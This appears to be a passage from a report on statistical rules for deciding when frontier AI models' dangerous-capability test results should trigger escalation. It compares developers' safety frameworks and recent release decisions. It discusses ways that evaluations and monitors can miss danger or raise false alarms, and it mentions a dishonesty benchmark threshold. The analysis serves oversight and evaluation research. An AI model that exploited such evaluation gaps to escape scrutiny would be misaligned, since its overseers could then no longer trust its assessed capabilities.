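Li's rule for simultaneous alarms needs adjusting for dangerous capabilities. The method attributes the alarms to a change in the judge whenever both occur close together, because a changed judge makes the system's alarm unreliable. If a checkpoint became more dangerous in the same week that the provider updated the judge, a developer following this rule could dismiss a real increase. It is safer to have people, or the old version of the judge, regrade the new checkpoint's answers.

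### Alarms that never stop

Ville's inequality protects the developer only if the null hypothesis describes harmless data. Han and Qu tested this on software that corrects forecasts of quantities such as weather, electricity use and traffic. Their monitor ranks each new error against recent ones and accumulates the evidence in an e-process. It assumes the errors are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

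Han and Qu ran three versions of the monitor on real data with no artificial errors added. All 135 runs raised an alarm, whereas the theory allows an average of about seven at the 5% level. The same code raised an alarm in at most one of 60 runs on synthetic exchangeable scores, so a programming error did not cause the alarms. When e-detectors replaced the monitor, they also raised alarms in all 135 runs, even at an alarm level of 100,000.

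The real data may have contained changes that made some alarms correct, so the researchers also ran the full forecasting system on synthetic data with no change. The monitor raised alarms in 60 of 60 runs. The system's errors can therefore depend on their order even when nothing in the data changes, although this test didn't show which part of the system was responsible. In the real forecasts, successive targets shared 95 of their 96 values, which was one source of dependence.

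The alarms did harm because the system responded to each one by adapting more aggressively. In one weather run, this made an existing spike in the error about 12 times larger. Han and Qu recommend running the deployed monitor on data known to satisfy the null hypothesis, as with the null-calibration checks on p-values, and reporting how often it raises an alarm. They note that none of the available detection methods limits the harm from responding to a false alarm.

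A developer can break the null hypothesis in a similar way by running the same 50 tasks at every checkpoint. Suppose the model always passes or always fails a given task, and its true success rate stays at exactly 10%. There is a 12% chance that the suite contains eight or more tasks the model can pass. With eight, every run multiplies the e-value by 1.8, which counts the same unlucky draw of tasks as new evidence each time. The alarm goes off by the sixth checkpoint, although the true success rate has not changed. The false alarm rate is therefore at least 12% in the long run, not 5%.

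### Using one suite to tune and to judge

Reuse also causes problems when developers use a suite to choose between versions of a model. Suppose a developer tries ten kinds of safety training, none of which works, so that all ten versions still have a true success rate of 10%. If the developer tests each on 50 fresh tasks, the lowest score will average two successes, or 4%. There is a 29% chance that at least one version passes the rule-out test. The developer can avoid this selection bias by choosing a version on one suite and judging it on tasks that were not used to choose it. The chance of wrongful release then returns to 3.4%.

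In *BRIDGE*, Sunaryono (2026) measures selection bias in updates to conventional classifiers, including clinical prediction models. Under the naive rule, the developer picks whichever of several candidate updates scores best on validation data and accepts it if it beats the old model by any margin on the same data. A false improvement is an accepted update that does no better than the old model on separate data.

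BRIDGE, the acceptance gate that Sunaryono proposes, divides the labelled data into three parts. It selects an update using two parts and tests it on the third, then repeats this so that each part is used once for testing. It accepts the update only if a lower confidence bound on the gain exceeds a minimum margin. It then selects the final update again using all three parts.

| Data | False improvements among accepted updates, naive rule | With BRIDGE |
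|---|---|---|
| 11 new datasets | 19.1% | 1.1% |
| Synthetic tasks | 20.7% | 1.7% |
| 12 retrospective clinical tasks | 20.0% | 0% |
| 39 supporting datasets | 12.5% | 0.5% |
| 14 datasets from the OpenML collection | 25.6% | 1.0% |

These rates count only accepted updates, so a gate could achieve a low rate simply by accepting very few. To check this, Sunaryono randomly sampled as many of the naive rule's accepted updates as BRIDGE had accepted, and found more false improvements in the sample than among BRIDGE's updates. False improvements were much more common among small gains. They made up 38% to 64% of accepted updates with a gain of half a percentage point or less, compared with 0% to 4% of those with a gain above two points.

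None of this evidence concerns language models, and the method needs a fair amount of data. The standard design uses 1,800 labelled examples for choosing and judging, split into three parts of 600. Splitting 50 dangerous tasks the same way would leave about 17 in each part, too few to show that a safeguard works unless its effect is very large.

Other methods protect a test set that developers consult many times. The Ladder mechanism, designed for machine learning competitions, reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set amount, and otherwise repeats the old one. This makes it hard for competitors to learn from small chance differences and exploit them. The reusable holdout method compares a model's score on its training data with its score on hidden data, and reveals information about the hidden data only when the two scores differ noticeably. It also adds some random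 noise.

Either could keep a suite reliable for longer during training, when a team mainly wants to know whether a change has helped. But learning that a score has not improved by enough doesn't tell the team which side of a 10% capability threshold the model is on. For the release decision, the developer still needs tasks that nobody has used for tuning, and those tasks can't provide the same protection once the team has changed the model in response to the results.

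## Choosing the cutoff from costs and prior odds

A test can limit how often a developer makes each kind of error, but deciding how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed danger requires judging how much harm each error does. In the example, raising the cutoff from five successes to ten cuts the share of models stopped from 57% to 2.45% among those with a true success rate of 10%, but raises the share missed from 2% to 44% among those with a true success rate of 20%.

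Birnbaum (1977) describes a standard case of this problem, in which a lamp manufacturer tests a sample and must decide whether to put the whole batch on the market. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, showed how to control the two types of error but left the balance between them to the investigator. With frontier models, the people affected may disagree about that balance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that some stakeholders will more readily accept unnecessary audits, while others will more readily accept that a dangerous system escapes scrutiny.

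### The expected-cost rule

Let $C_{FA}$ be the cost of a false alarm, $C_{MD}$ the cost of a missed danger, and *p* the probability that the model is dangerous, given everything the developer knows. Escalating costs $(1-p)\,C_{FA}$ on average, and releasing costs $p\,C_{MD}$. Escalation is therefore cheaper when

$$p > \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FA}+C_{MD}}.$$

If a missed danger and a false alarm are equally bad, the developer should escalate when danger is more likely than not. If a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should escalate when the chance of danger is above 1%.

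The value of *p* depends on how plausible danger was before the test. Suppose every model is either harmless, with a success rate of 10% (just under the capability threshold), or dangerous, with a success rate of 20%. The prior chance that a model is dangerous is 10%. Out of 1,000 evaluations with a cutoff of ten successes, about 100 involve a dangerous model, and 56 of these trigger the alarm. The other 900 involve a harmless model, and 22 of these trigger it. After an alarm, the probability of danger is therefore 56 in 78, or 72%. After nine successes or fewer, it is 44 in 922, or 4.8%.

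If the alarm doesn't go off, the odds are about 20 to 1 against danger, so the developer should release only if a missed danger is less than about 20 times as bad as a false alarm. If it is worse than that, the developer should escalate whether or not the alarm goes off, so the test can't change the decision. The table shows how these figures depend on the prior.

| Prior chance of the 20% model | Chance of danger after an alarm | Chance of danger after a quiet result | Release after a quiet result is right if a missed danger costs less than |
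|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19% | 0.5% | 218 false alarms |
| 10% | 72% | 4.8% | 20 false alarms |
| 30% | 91% | 16% | 5 false alarms |
| 50% | 96% | 31% | 2.2 false alarms |

### From costs to a cutoff

These probabilities depend only on whether the alarm went off, but the exact score is more informative. With a 10% prior, the chance of danger is 51% after exactly ten successes, 31% after nine and 1.7% after five. A developer who releases a model after nine successes because the alarm did not go off is treating a 31% chance of danger as if it were 4.8%.

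To use the score, the developer multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which for *k* successes in 50 tasks is $2^k(8/9)^{50-k}$. The rule then says to escalate when

$$\text{prior odds} \times 2^k\left(\tfrac{8}{9}\right)^{50-k} > \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{MD}}.$$

Each additional success multiplies the left side by 2.25, so escalation is worthwhile at every score from some minimum upward. Setting the cutoff at that minimum gives the lowest expected cost.

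| Cost of a missed danger, in false alarms | Cutoff with a 1% prior | Cutoff with a 10% prior | Cutoff with a 50% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 10 | 8 |
| 10 | 11 | 8 | 5 |
| 100 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 2 | always escalate |

With a 10% prior, the conventional cutoff of ten is best only if a missed danger costs between about one and 2.2 times as much as a false alarm. Few people worried about biological weapons would accept that ratio. If a missed danger costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, the best cutoff is seven. Lowering the cutoff from ten to seven then reduces the average cost per evaluation from 0.91 to 0.41 times the cost of a false alarm.

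A cutoff of two gives the same rule as the rule-out test, which permits release only if the model has at most one success. A developer can therefore reach this rule by starting with even odds and treating a missed danger as 100 times worse than a false alarm. In the bottom right cell, no score on 50 tasks can justify release, which would require 59 tasks with no successes.

Kaur uses the same rule to set the size of a safety benchmark. Suppose a regulator starts from even odds that the harm rate is elevated and considers an unsafe deployment 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. A clean result must then reduce those odds by a factor of 100. If the alternative is half the elevated rate, this takes 915 prompts for an elevated rate of 1%, 9,204 for 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%.

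### Fixed error rates or expected costs

Neyman and Pearson's approach is to fix the false alarm rate and then choose the test with the most power. Its great advantage is that the guarantee on false alarms doesn't depend on a prior. A regulator and a developer who disagree about how likely danger is can still agree that a cutoff of ten stops a model at 10% no more than 2.45% of the time.

Gelman, in *(Trying to) clear up a misunderstanding about decision analysis and significance testing*, argues that decisions should follow from costs and benefits rather than from statistical significance. His example is a company considering an innovation that costs 10,000 dollars. The company's prior for the benefit is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 100,000 dollars. If the experiment has a standard error of 10,000 dollars, the company should adopt the innovation when the estimated benefit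 exceeds 10,100 dollars. If the standard error is 100,000 dollars, the cutoff is 20,000 dollars. Requiring an estimate two standard errors above zero would instead set the cutoffs at 20,000 and 200,000 dollars. To match the cost-based rule, the significance level would have to change with the precision of the experiment.

The suite shows the same effect. With a 10% prior and a cost ratio of 20, the best cutoff for 50 tasks is seven successes, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.23. For 200 tasks it is 29 successes, with a p-value of about 0.03. A developer who uses a 5% significance level for both therefore requires too many successes before acting with 50 tasks, and slightly too few with 200.

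Gelman also derives the expected-cost formula given above, but he doubts that it describes real decisions. It uses one fixed loss for each kind of mistake, so a gain of a billion dollars counts the same as a gain of 50 cents. Similarly, the two-model example leaves out the possibility that a model that succeeds at 40% of dangerous tasks could do much more harm than one that succeeds at 20%. This omission matters less when scores are low. Seven successes are about 1,800 times as probable from a 20% model as from a 40% model, so the possibility of a 40% model hardly affects the decision at that score unless such a model is vastly more harmful or can hide its ability.

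Gelman concedes that significance tests are a shared standard, which makes results easier to compare and communicate, and that Bayesian decision analysis gives researchers many more ways to make mistakes or cheat. The second concern is serious when a developer assesses its own product. For example, with a cost ratio of 100, lowering the prior from 10% to 1% raises the cutoff from five to eight, and the chance of missing a model at 20% rises from 2% to 19%. In a comment on Gelman's post, the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo objects that even calling a result "inconclusive" implies a threshold.

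A developer can combine the two approaches by using costs and a prior to choose the cutoff before the test, then publishing the cutoff's error rates. Outsiders who reject the prior can still judge the cutoff by those rates, but they can't verify the rates if the developer changes the cutoff after seeing the score.

### Stakes that change after the test

A developer sometimes has good reason to change the cutoff after a test. For example, it might learn that a planned safeguard doesn't work, which raises the cost of a missed danger. Under the expected-cost rule, the developer recalculates the cutoff with the new costs. Chugg, Lardy and colleagues (2025) point out in *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* that Bayesian methods handle such changes without modification, but can't limit the type I error rate without relying on a prior.

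The significance level for an ordinary p-value can't be changed after seeing the data, because the error guarantee holds only for a level fixed in advance. Chugg and colleagues give the example of an epidemiologist who would reject at any p-value up to 0.10, so her true error rate is 10%.

Grünwald (2022), in *Beyond Neyman-Pearson*, shows that the problem also affects decisions with several possible actions. Suppose a decision-maker wants the average loss from overreacting to be at most one unit when the null hypothesis is true. Three actions of increasing severity would cost 20, 100 and 500 units if they turned out to be unnecessary. A natural rule is to take the most severe action whose cost, multiplied by the p-value, is at most one. The decision-maker then takes the first action for p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, the second between 0.002 and 0.01, and the third below that. The average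 loss is

$$0.04 \times 20 + 0.008 \times 100 + 0.002 \times 500 = 2.6,$$

which is 2.6 times the intended limit. In a second example, the data influence which action is on offer, and the average loss is three times the limit. Adding more actions can make it grow without bound.

Grünwald replaces the p-value with 1 divided by an e-value. The decision-maker then takes the most severe action whose loss is no more than the e-value times the limit. Since an e-value averages at most 1 under the null hypothesis, the average loss stays within the limit, even if someone chooses the list of actions after seeing the data.

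The same reasoning applies to a staged release. Suppose the null hypothesis is that the model succeeds on at least 10% of dangerous tasks, and the developer accepts an average harm of one unit. If the model is dangerous, giving it to vetted testers would do 10 units of harm and releasing it publicly would do 50. The e-value against danger from the previous section is 71 if the model fails all 50 tasks, 13 if it succeeds on one and 2.4 if it succeeds on two. The developer may therefore release the model publicly after no successes, give it to testers after one, and must withhold it after two or more. The guarantee still holds if the developer thinks of an intermediate release only after seeing the score.

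The developer must still choose the e-value before the test and set the acceptable average harm independently of the results. The guarantee concerns an average over all evaluations, so it doesn't mean that only 1% of models with an e-value of 100 will turn out to be dangerous.

Statisticians still debate whether this is the right guarantee. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) acknowledges there may be other ways to define validity when the error level depends on the data. The e-value guarantee divides the false alarm rate at each announced level by that level, and requires the average of these ratios to be at most 1. A rival criterion requires only that the overall false alarm rate not exceed the average announced level.

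A small example shows the difference. Suppose a developer announces a 9% level in half of its evaluations and never raises an alarm in them. In the other half it announces a 1% level and raises false alarms 10% of the time. Its overall false alarm rate is 5%, equal to the average announced level, so it meets the rival criterion. But its "1%" alarms occur ten times as often as announced, and the average ratio is 5, so it fails the e-value criterion. Koning (2026), in *Axioms for validity*, proves that the e-value criterion is the only one that satisfies three conditions:

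- Validity depends only on how often each decision occurs.
- The criterion agrees with classical testing when the level is fixed.
- Choosing at random between valid procedures gives a valid procedure, and choosing at random between invalid ones gives an invalid one.

The third condition is probably the easiest to dispute. Koning shows that ordinary p-values violate it, because choosing between two invalid p-values by coin toss can produce a valid one.

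### When nobody can estimate the costs

The expected-cost rule requires the cost of a catastrophe and the prior probability that a new model could help cause one, but nobody knows either value. Published frameworks don't provide them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds that one framework implicitly ranks capabilities by the probability and severity of harm but gives minimal detail on how the developer determined either.

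The difficulty of estimating the costs is a less serious objection than it seems, for two reasons. First, any cutoff implies a view of the costs. A developer who chooses a cutoff of five and considers a 10% prior reasonable is acting as if a missed danger were between 56 and 127 times as bad as a false alarm. The developer can ask whether it believes that, which is easier than estimating the ratio from scratch. Second, the cutoff depends only on the cost ratio multiplied by the prior odds, and it changes slowly as that product changes. Two people whose values for the product differ by a factor of ten will choose cutoffs about three successes apart. That gap is large on 50 tasks, but much smaller than the tenfold difference behind it. If someone insists that the cost of a missed danger is infinite, though, the rule never allows release.

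Other industries often set risk limits directly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that under US aviation rules, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

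The paper recommends that AI companies define risk thresholds too, but use them mainly to help set capability thresholds. The company decides how much risk is acceptable, models the path from capability to harm, and finds the capability level above which the risk exceeds that limit. In an invented example, malicious users make 20 serious attempts a year, the model helps with a fraction *r* of them, and 1 in 200 of those leads to a disaster. The yearly risk is about $20 \times r/200$, or 0.1*r*. If the acceptable risk is 1% a year, the capability threshold is *r* = 10%. With 200 attempts a year, the threshold falls to 1%.

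That sensitivity is why the paper argues against letting risk estimates determine decisions on their own. It describes the estimates as highly unreliable and warns that strict limits would give companies a reason to produce artificially low ones. It still argues that risk thresholds can prevent motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable and help companies allocate safety resources consistently, and it says regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set these thresholds. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) explores using Bayesian networks, which break a risk into linked probabilities, to support such decisions under uncertainty.

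A developer can also choose the cutoff from a risk limit, without putting a number on the harm of a false alarm. Suppose the developer accepts at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that an evaluation ends with the release of a model at 20%. With a 10% prior, the rule may miss such a model at most 1% of the time, which requires a cutoff of four. This cutoff would also stop 75% of models at 10%, and the risk limit alone doesn't determine whether that is too many.

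All of these methods also need a baseline for measuring harm. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers variously compare a new model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* warns that comparisons with earlier AI systems can gradually normalise intolerable risks. For example, under the expected-cost rule with a 10% prior, the cutoff is five if a missed danger costs 100 times as much as a false alarm in total. But if the developer spreads that harm evenly over ten releases and compares each with the one before, the cost ratio is 10 every time and the cutoff rises to eight.

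### Safety margins and detection lag

Capability may also rise between tests, and safeguards take time to build. A developer can allow for this with a safety margin, acting at a lower score than it would if capability were going to stay the same.

Suppose a model's true success rate is 5% at the first test, 10% at the second and 15% at the third, with fresh tasks each time. A cutoff of ten has a 23% chance of raising an alarm by the end of the third test. A cutoff of five has a 96% chance of doing so, and a 61% chance of raising one by the end of the second. But if the model stays at 5%, a cutoff of ten would almost never raise a false alarm, while a cutoff of five would raise one in about 10% of tests, which gives a 35% chance of at least one over four tests.

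In *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han model the delay between the moment when AI systems cross a danger threshold and the moment when tests reveal it. They assume that danger lies on a single scale, that tests can be ordered along it, and that the evaluator's estimate is the highest level any test has revealed. They also assume no false positives. If the tests detect danger at a constant rate *k* per unit of the scale, the chance that a crossing remains undetected once the true level is *d* units past the threshold is

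$$P(\text{undetected}) = e^{-kd}.$$

Their illustration uses a danger scale from 0 to 10 with a threshold at 5, and danger rises by one unit per time step. The more sensitive tests detect the crossing after an average delay of 0.5 steps. Tests a quarter as sensitive have an average delay of 1.5 steps and just under a 10% chance of never detecting it. If evaluators have few tests for danger levels above 6, the chance of missing the crossing rises to about 10% for the more sensitive tests and 40% for the less sensitive ones. The chance of missing it exceeds 80% if the threshold itself lies in the poorly tested region.

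The formula also implies that, to have a 95% chance of a warning before the true threshold, the developer has to set the warning level about 3/*k* units below it. For the more sensitive tests in the illustration, *k* is about 2 and this margin is 1.5 units. For the less sensitive tests, the margin is 6 units, which is more than the distance from the threshold to the bottom of the scale, so an adequate margin is impossible with those tests.

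The figures are only illustrative. The three researchers say that the detection rate of real evaluations is hard to infer and that false positives are plausible in practice. Because the model excludes false positives, lowering the threshold appears to have no downside. The binomial example shows the increase in false positives that the model leaves out.

### One cutoff or several warning levels

With a single cutoff at ten successes, the developer takes no action after nine and responds in full after ten, although the two scores are almost equally worrying. The developer could instead set several cutoffs, with a stronger response at each higher one.

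The expected-cost rule can set a cutoff for each level of response, with lower cutoffs for responses that cost less when unnecessary. Suppose the prior is 10%, and unnecessary extra testing costs a hundredth as much as a missed danger, unnecessary safeguards cost a tenth as much, and an unnecessary halt costs as much as a missed danger. The 10% column of the cutoff table then gives cutoffs of five, eight and ten successes, respectively.

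| True success rate | No action (0 to 4) | More testing (5 to 7) | Safeguards (8 or 9) | Halt (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 10% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 43% | 45% | 10% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 2% | 17% | 25% | 56% |

Under the single cutoff of ten, the developer takes no action on a model at 20% in 44% of evaluations. With the graded levels, this falls to 2%, and models at 10% are still halted in only 2.5% of evaluations. The calculation somewhat favors the graded levels because it assumes that each response would prevent the harm, whereas more testing does so only if it leads to another response. If a response works half the time, the developer should halve the cost of a missed danger when calculating the cutoff for that response.

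Early levels also help a developer see a trend. Bova, Di Stefano and Han find that evaluators who focus on a distant threshold may not notice that models are approaching it, and may invest less in testing. They recommend dividing resources between tests of more severe dangers and tests near the current estimate of capability.

The disadvantage is that low levels produce many warnings about harmless models. Among the barriers to effective testing, the three researchers list the dismissal of early warnings as false positives, which they note is common when a deadline is tight. A developer who has seen several models reach five successes without consequence could easily start treating eight as harmless too. Each level therefore needs a specific response that the developer commits to before the test, and the response at the lowest level has to be easy enough to carry out every time.

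## What developers' frameworks specify

Developers' published frameworks describe capability thresholds at length but contain very few cutoffs for test results. They usually state which capabilities call for stronger safeguards, but leave developers to decide after testing whether the results show that a model has those capabilities.

### Thresholds in words

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks several kinds of dangerous capability and sets two levels, High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, if it can find unknown flaws across many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The framework also provides for "indicator thresholds", which are scores on automated tests that OpenAI fixes in advance as a sign that a model may have reached a level, but it doesn't give their values.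 OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, and no finished version had appeared by early December. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, adds that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from there to customers.

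Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in July 2026, states that Anthropic can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It asks instead for analysis and arguments that make a strong case for safety.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, uses Critical Capability Levels, which are capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a process that begins with early-warning evaluations and ends with a "holistic" assessment of whether the risk is acceptable. In April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new levels but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited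 external accountability.

The only plain numerical release rule is in xAI (2025), which promised quantitative thresholds. The rule permitted deployment if the model's dishonesty rate was below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. In June, xAI (2026) replaced that document with a framework that follows the European Union's code of practice. METR's comparison of safety policies lists Meta's conditions for halting development and its commitments on how often to evaluate, but it covers an older version of Meta's framework.

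In the table, "none found" means that a search found no such statement, which is weaker evidence than finding none in a full reading.

| Framework | What sets off escalation | Numerical cutoff | Burden of proof | Sample size, error rates, repeated runs | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | A High or Critical capability, described in words | Indicator thresholds, values not given | None found in the text; in two cyber decisions, on showing safety | None found | None found |
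| Anthropic, version 3.4 | A capability described in words, or doubled AI progress | A factor of 2 for AI progress; a factor of 5 for the cost of replacing its researchers | Anthropic determines whether a threshold is met; above it, the developer should argue for safety | Past rate of progress must span three model generations; otherwise none found | None found |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | A critical level, with lower tracked levels in some domains | None found | None found | None found | Some safeguards start before the critical level; size not found |
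| xAI, August 2025 | A dishonesty rate of 1 in 2 or more on MASK blocks deployment | Yes | On showing a low enough score | None found | None found |
| xAI, June 2026 | Thresholds of significance and severity | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| Meta, 2025 | The model would uniquely enable a catastrophic outcome | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Risk tiers that each provider defines | None | On showing that the risk is acceptable | Rigour and reproducibility required, no figures | Required, no size given |

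The last row is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for providers of the most capable models to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires evaluations to be internally valid, to carry over to conditions outside the test, and to be reproducible. It also requires a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and for improvements after the test. This comes closer to a statistical specification than the companies' own frameworks do, but it doesn't set the number of tasks, so a provider could comply with 50 or 5,000. California's law also leaves the thresholds to the developer. OpenAI (2026) responded to both sets of rules with a separate Frontier Governance Framework and kept the *Preparedness Framework* as its foundation.

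xAI's old rule shows that a number isn't enough. A model with a true dishonesty rate of exactly 50% would pass about half the time, as with any rule that sets the cutoff at the threshold. Sampling error isn't the main problem, though, because on 1,000 independent questions a model at 53% would pass only about 3% of the time. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. If that is right, the rule measures the wrong thing quite accurately.

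### A threshold of two

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is partly numerical, and the company has come very close to meeting it. Anthropic would meet it if its models became able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost (within a factor of five). It would also meet the threshold if it were to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the rate it would see without significant help from AI, provided that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

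Doubling the rate doubles the exponent. In Anthropic's example, if a normal year multiplies effective scale by 9, a year at double the rate multiplies it by 81. A year at 1.97 times the normal rate would multiply it by about 76.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article written with the help of a bot, says that Anthropic reported in August that its leading indicators showed acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". METR, which had seen the unredacted report, calculated that the private figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought the threshold might plausibly have been crossed by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

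The factor is the ratio of the current rate to a past one, so a baseline 1.5% lower would raise an estimate of 1.97 to 2. Suppose the estimate has a standard error of 0.3, a hypothetical but plausible figure. At the 5% level, an alarm test would then trigger action only at estimates of about 2.5 or more, and a rule-out test would clear Anthropic only at about 1.5 or less. An estimate of 1.97 is inconclusive under both tests, so the decision depends on whether someone must show that the factor has reached 2 or that it hasn't, which the definition of the threshold doesn't specify.

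On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current ones. A day earlier, its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had said, with some uncertainty, that the model didn't meet the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns a forecast.

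Acting on a forecast makes sense because the research behind faster progress is finished by the time benchmarks show it, but a forecast is harder to check. According to Zinner, the filing doesn't identify the future models, the expected acceleration or the date, and Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing forecasts of how future models would score.

### Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.3-Codex

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections, a stricter set of safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic had concluded that it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the weapons threshold that requires these protections, though it hadn't determined that the model had reached it. It had been able to rule this out for earlier models.

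Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as it stood that month, allowed Anthropic to deploy a model if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards and then confirmed that the model didn't need stronger ones. The first condition is a rule-out test with a safety margin, and Opus 4 failed it. The policy left the size of the margin to judgement. In the running example, one success in 50 tasks is just low enough to rule out a 10% success rate, but reasonable assessors could disagree about whether such a model is sufficiently far below the threshold.

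An earlier version of the policy specified a sixfold buffer in scale between the tested model and a dangerous one. Anthropic (2026) admits in its history of the policy that the evaluations in one domain weren't designed to establish that buffer. Anthropic couldn't predict the buffer confidently with its techniques, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. Some of the evaluations also lacked basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers. A numerical margin in a framework therefore offers little protection unless the tests can measure it.

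OpenAI made a similar decision in February 2026, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. This also resembles a rule-out test, because the safeguards applied by default.

Both decisions depend on how much doubt the developer will accept. No finite test can exclude a capability completely, so, taken literally, "cannot rule out" applies to every model. In the running example, two successes in 50 tasks give a rule-out p-value of 0.11, which is enough to rule out danger at the 15% level but not at the 5% level. Neither company stated such a level when announcing its decision, so each relied on judgement where a formal test would use an error rate.

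### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on internal evaluations over the previous few days and expert assessments. By 1 September, after gathering more evidence and running more evaluations, it believed that Astra met the Critical threshold. *Path to Astra* calls Astra the first model to receive that designation.

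The first stage resembles a failed rule-out test, and the second resembles a successful alarm test. Between the two stages, Astra was in the inconclusive range. If the later evaluations had looked reassuring, OpenAI would have needed a rule, fixed in August, for how much reassurance was enough. Without that rule, it could have kept retesting the model until it passed.

Positive findings are easier to defend in cybersecurity than in most fields, since anyone can check whether an exploit works. But someone still has to decide what counts as "many" systems or as "well-protected". On 5 November OpenAI also rated GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 high-severity flaws in Firefox, and that it helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588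 of them previously unknown. The Critical definition concerns a model working without a person guiding each step. These counts come from researchers working with the model, so on their own they don't establish that it can work that way.

### Mythos 5 and the novel weapons threshold

In June 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It nevertheless judged that the model hadn't crossed CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

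The two findings are compatible. Under the current wording, a model reaches CB-2 if it can functionally substitute for scarce human expertise. This means a well-funded team could design and deploy a weapon from start to finish using the model in place of one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model could speed up such a team considerably without replacing the specialist.

This decision resembles an alarm test, because the model stayed below the threshold unless the evidence showed the full capability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, describes some weaknesses as "disqualifying" for CB-2. Such a criterion can easily miss dangerous models. Suppose a model that can replace the specialist is tested on five skills, and testing error makes it look weak on each one 20% of the time. If a single weakness disqualifies it and the errors are independent,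 the developer will place it below the threshold 67% of the time.

Anthropic limited the consequences of such a mistake by still giving Claude Fable 5, the general release of the same model, expanded biological safeguards. In effect, this was a graded response that applied some protection below the level that formally required it.

Anthropic revised the wording of this threshold on 26 May, two weeks before it published the finding, "to better track the threat model of concern". Outsiders can't tell whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the earlier threshold, or how much Anthropic knew about the model's scores when it changed the text. Nothing shows that those results influenced the change, and the old wording may well have been worse. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists the changes made since the previous report to both this threshold and the one for automated research.

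### Judging a model by its predecessor

Once a developer has assessed one model in depth, it can assess the next by comparison. Anthropic placed Opus 5.5 below CB-2 partly because the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the evaluations and had not improved on several of the disqualifying weaknesses.

This saves a great deal of expert time, and running both models on the same tasks removes much of the noise. But any error in the original judgement carries over to the comparison. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 places that model below CB-2 "with some uncertainty", and showing that Opus 5.5 is similar can't reduce that uncertainty.

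Small increases between releases can also add up to a large one. If success rates on dangerous tasks rise from 4% to 6%, 8%, 10% and 12% over four releases, each model differs only modestly from the last, but the fourth release exceeds a 10% threshold. If each model is tested on a separate sample of tasks, a developer would need about 2,500 tasks per model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 10% from 8% at the 5% significance level. Comparing each release with the last model that had a full assessment makes the cumulative change easier to detect.

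In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but doubts that Anthropic's biological assessments would detect in advance the release that crosses that threshold.

### The scoring rule comes first

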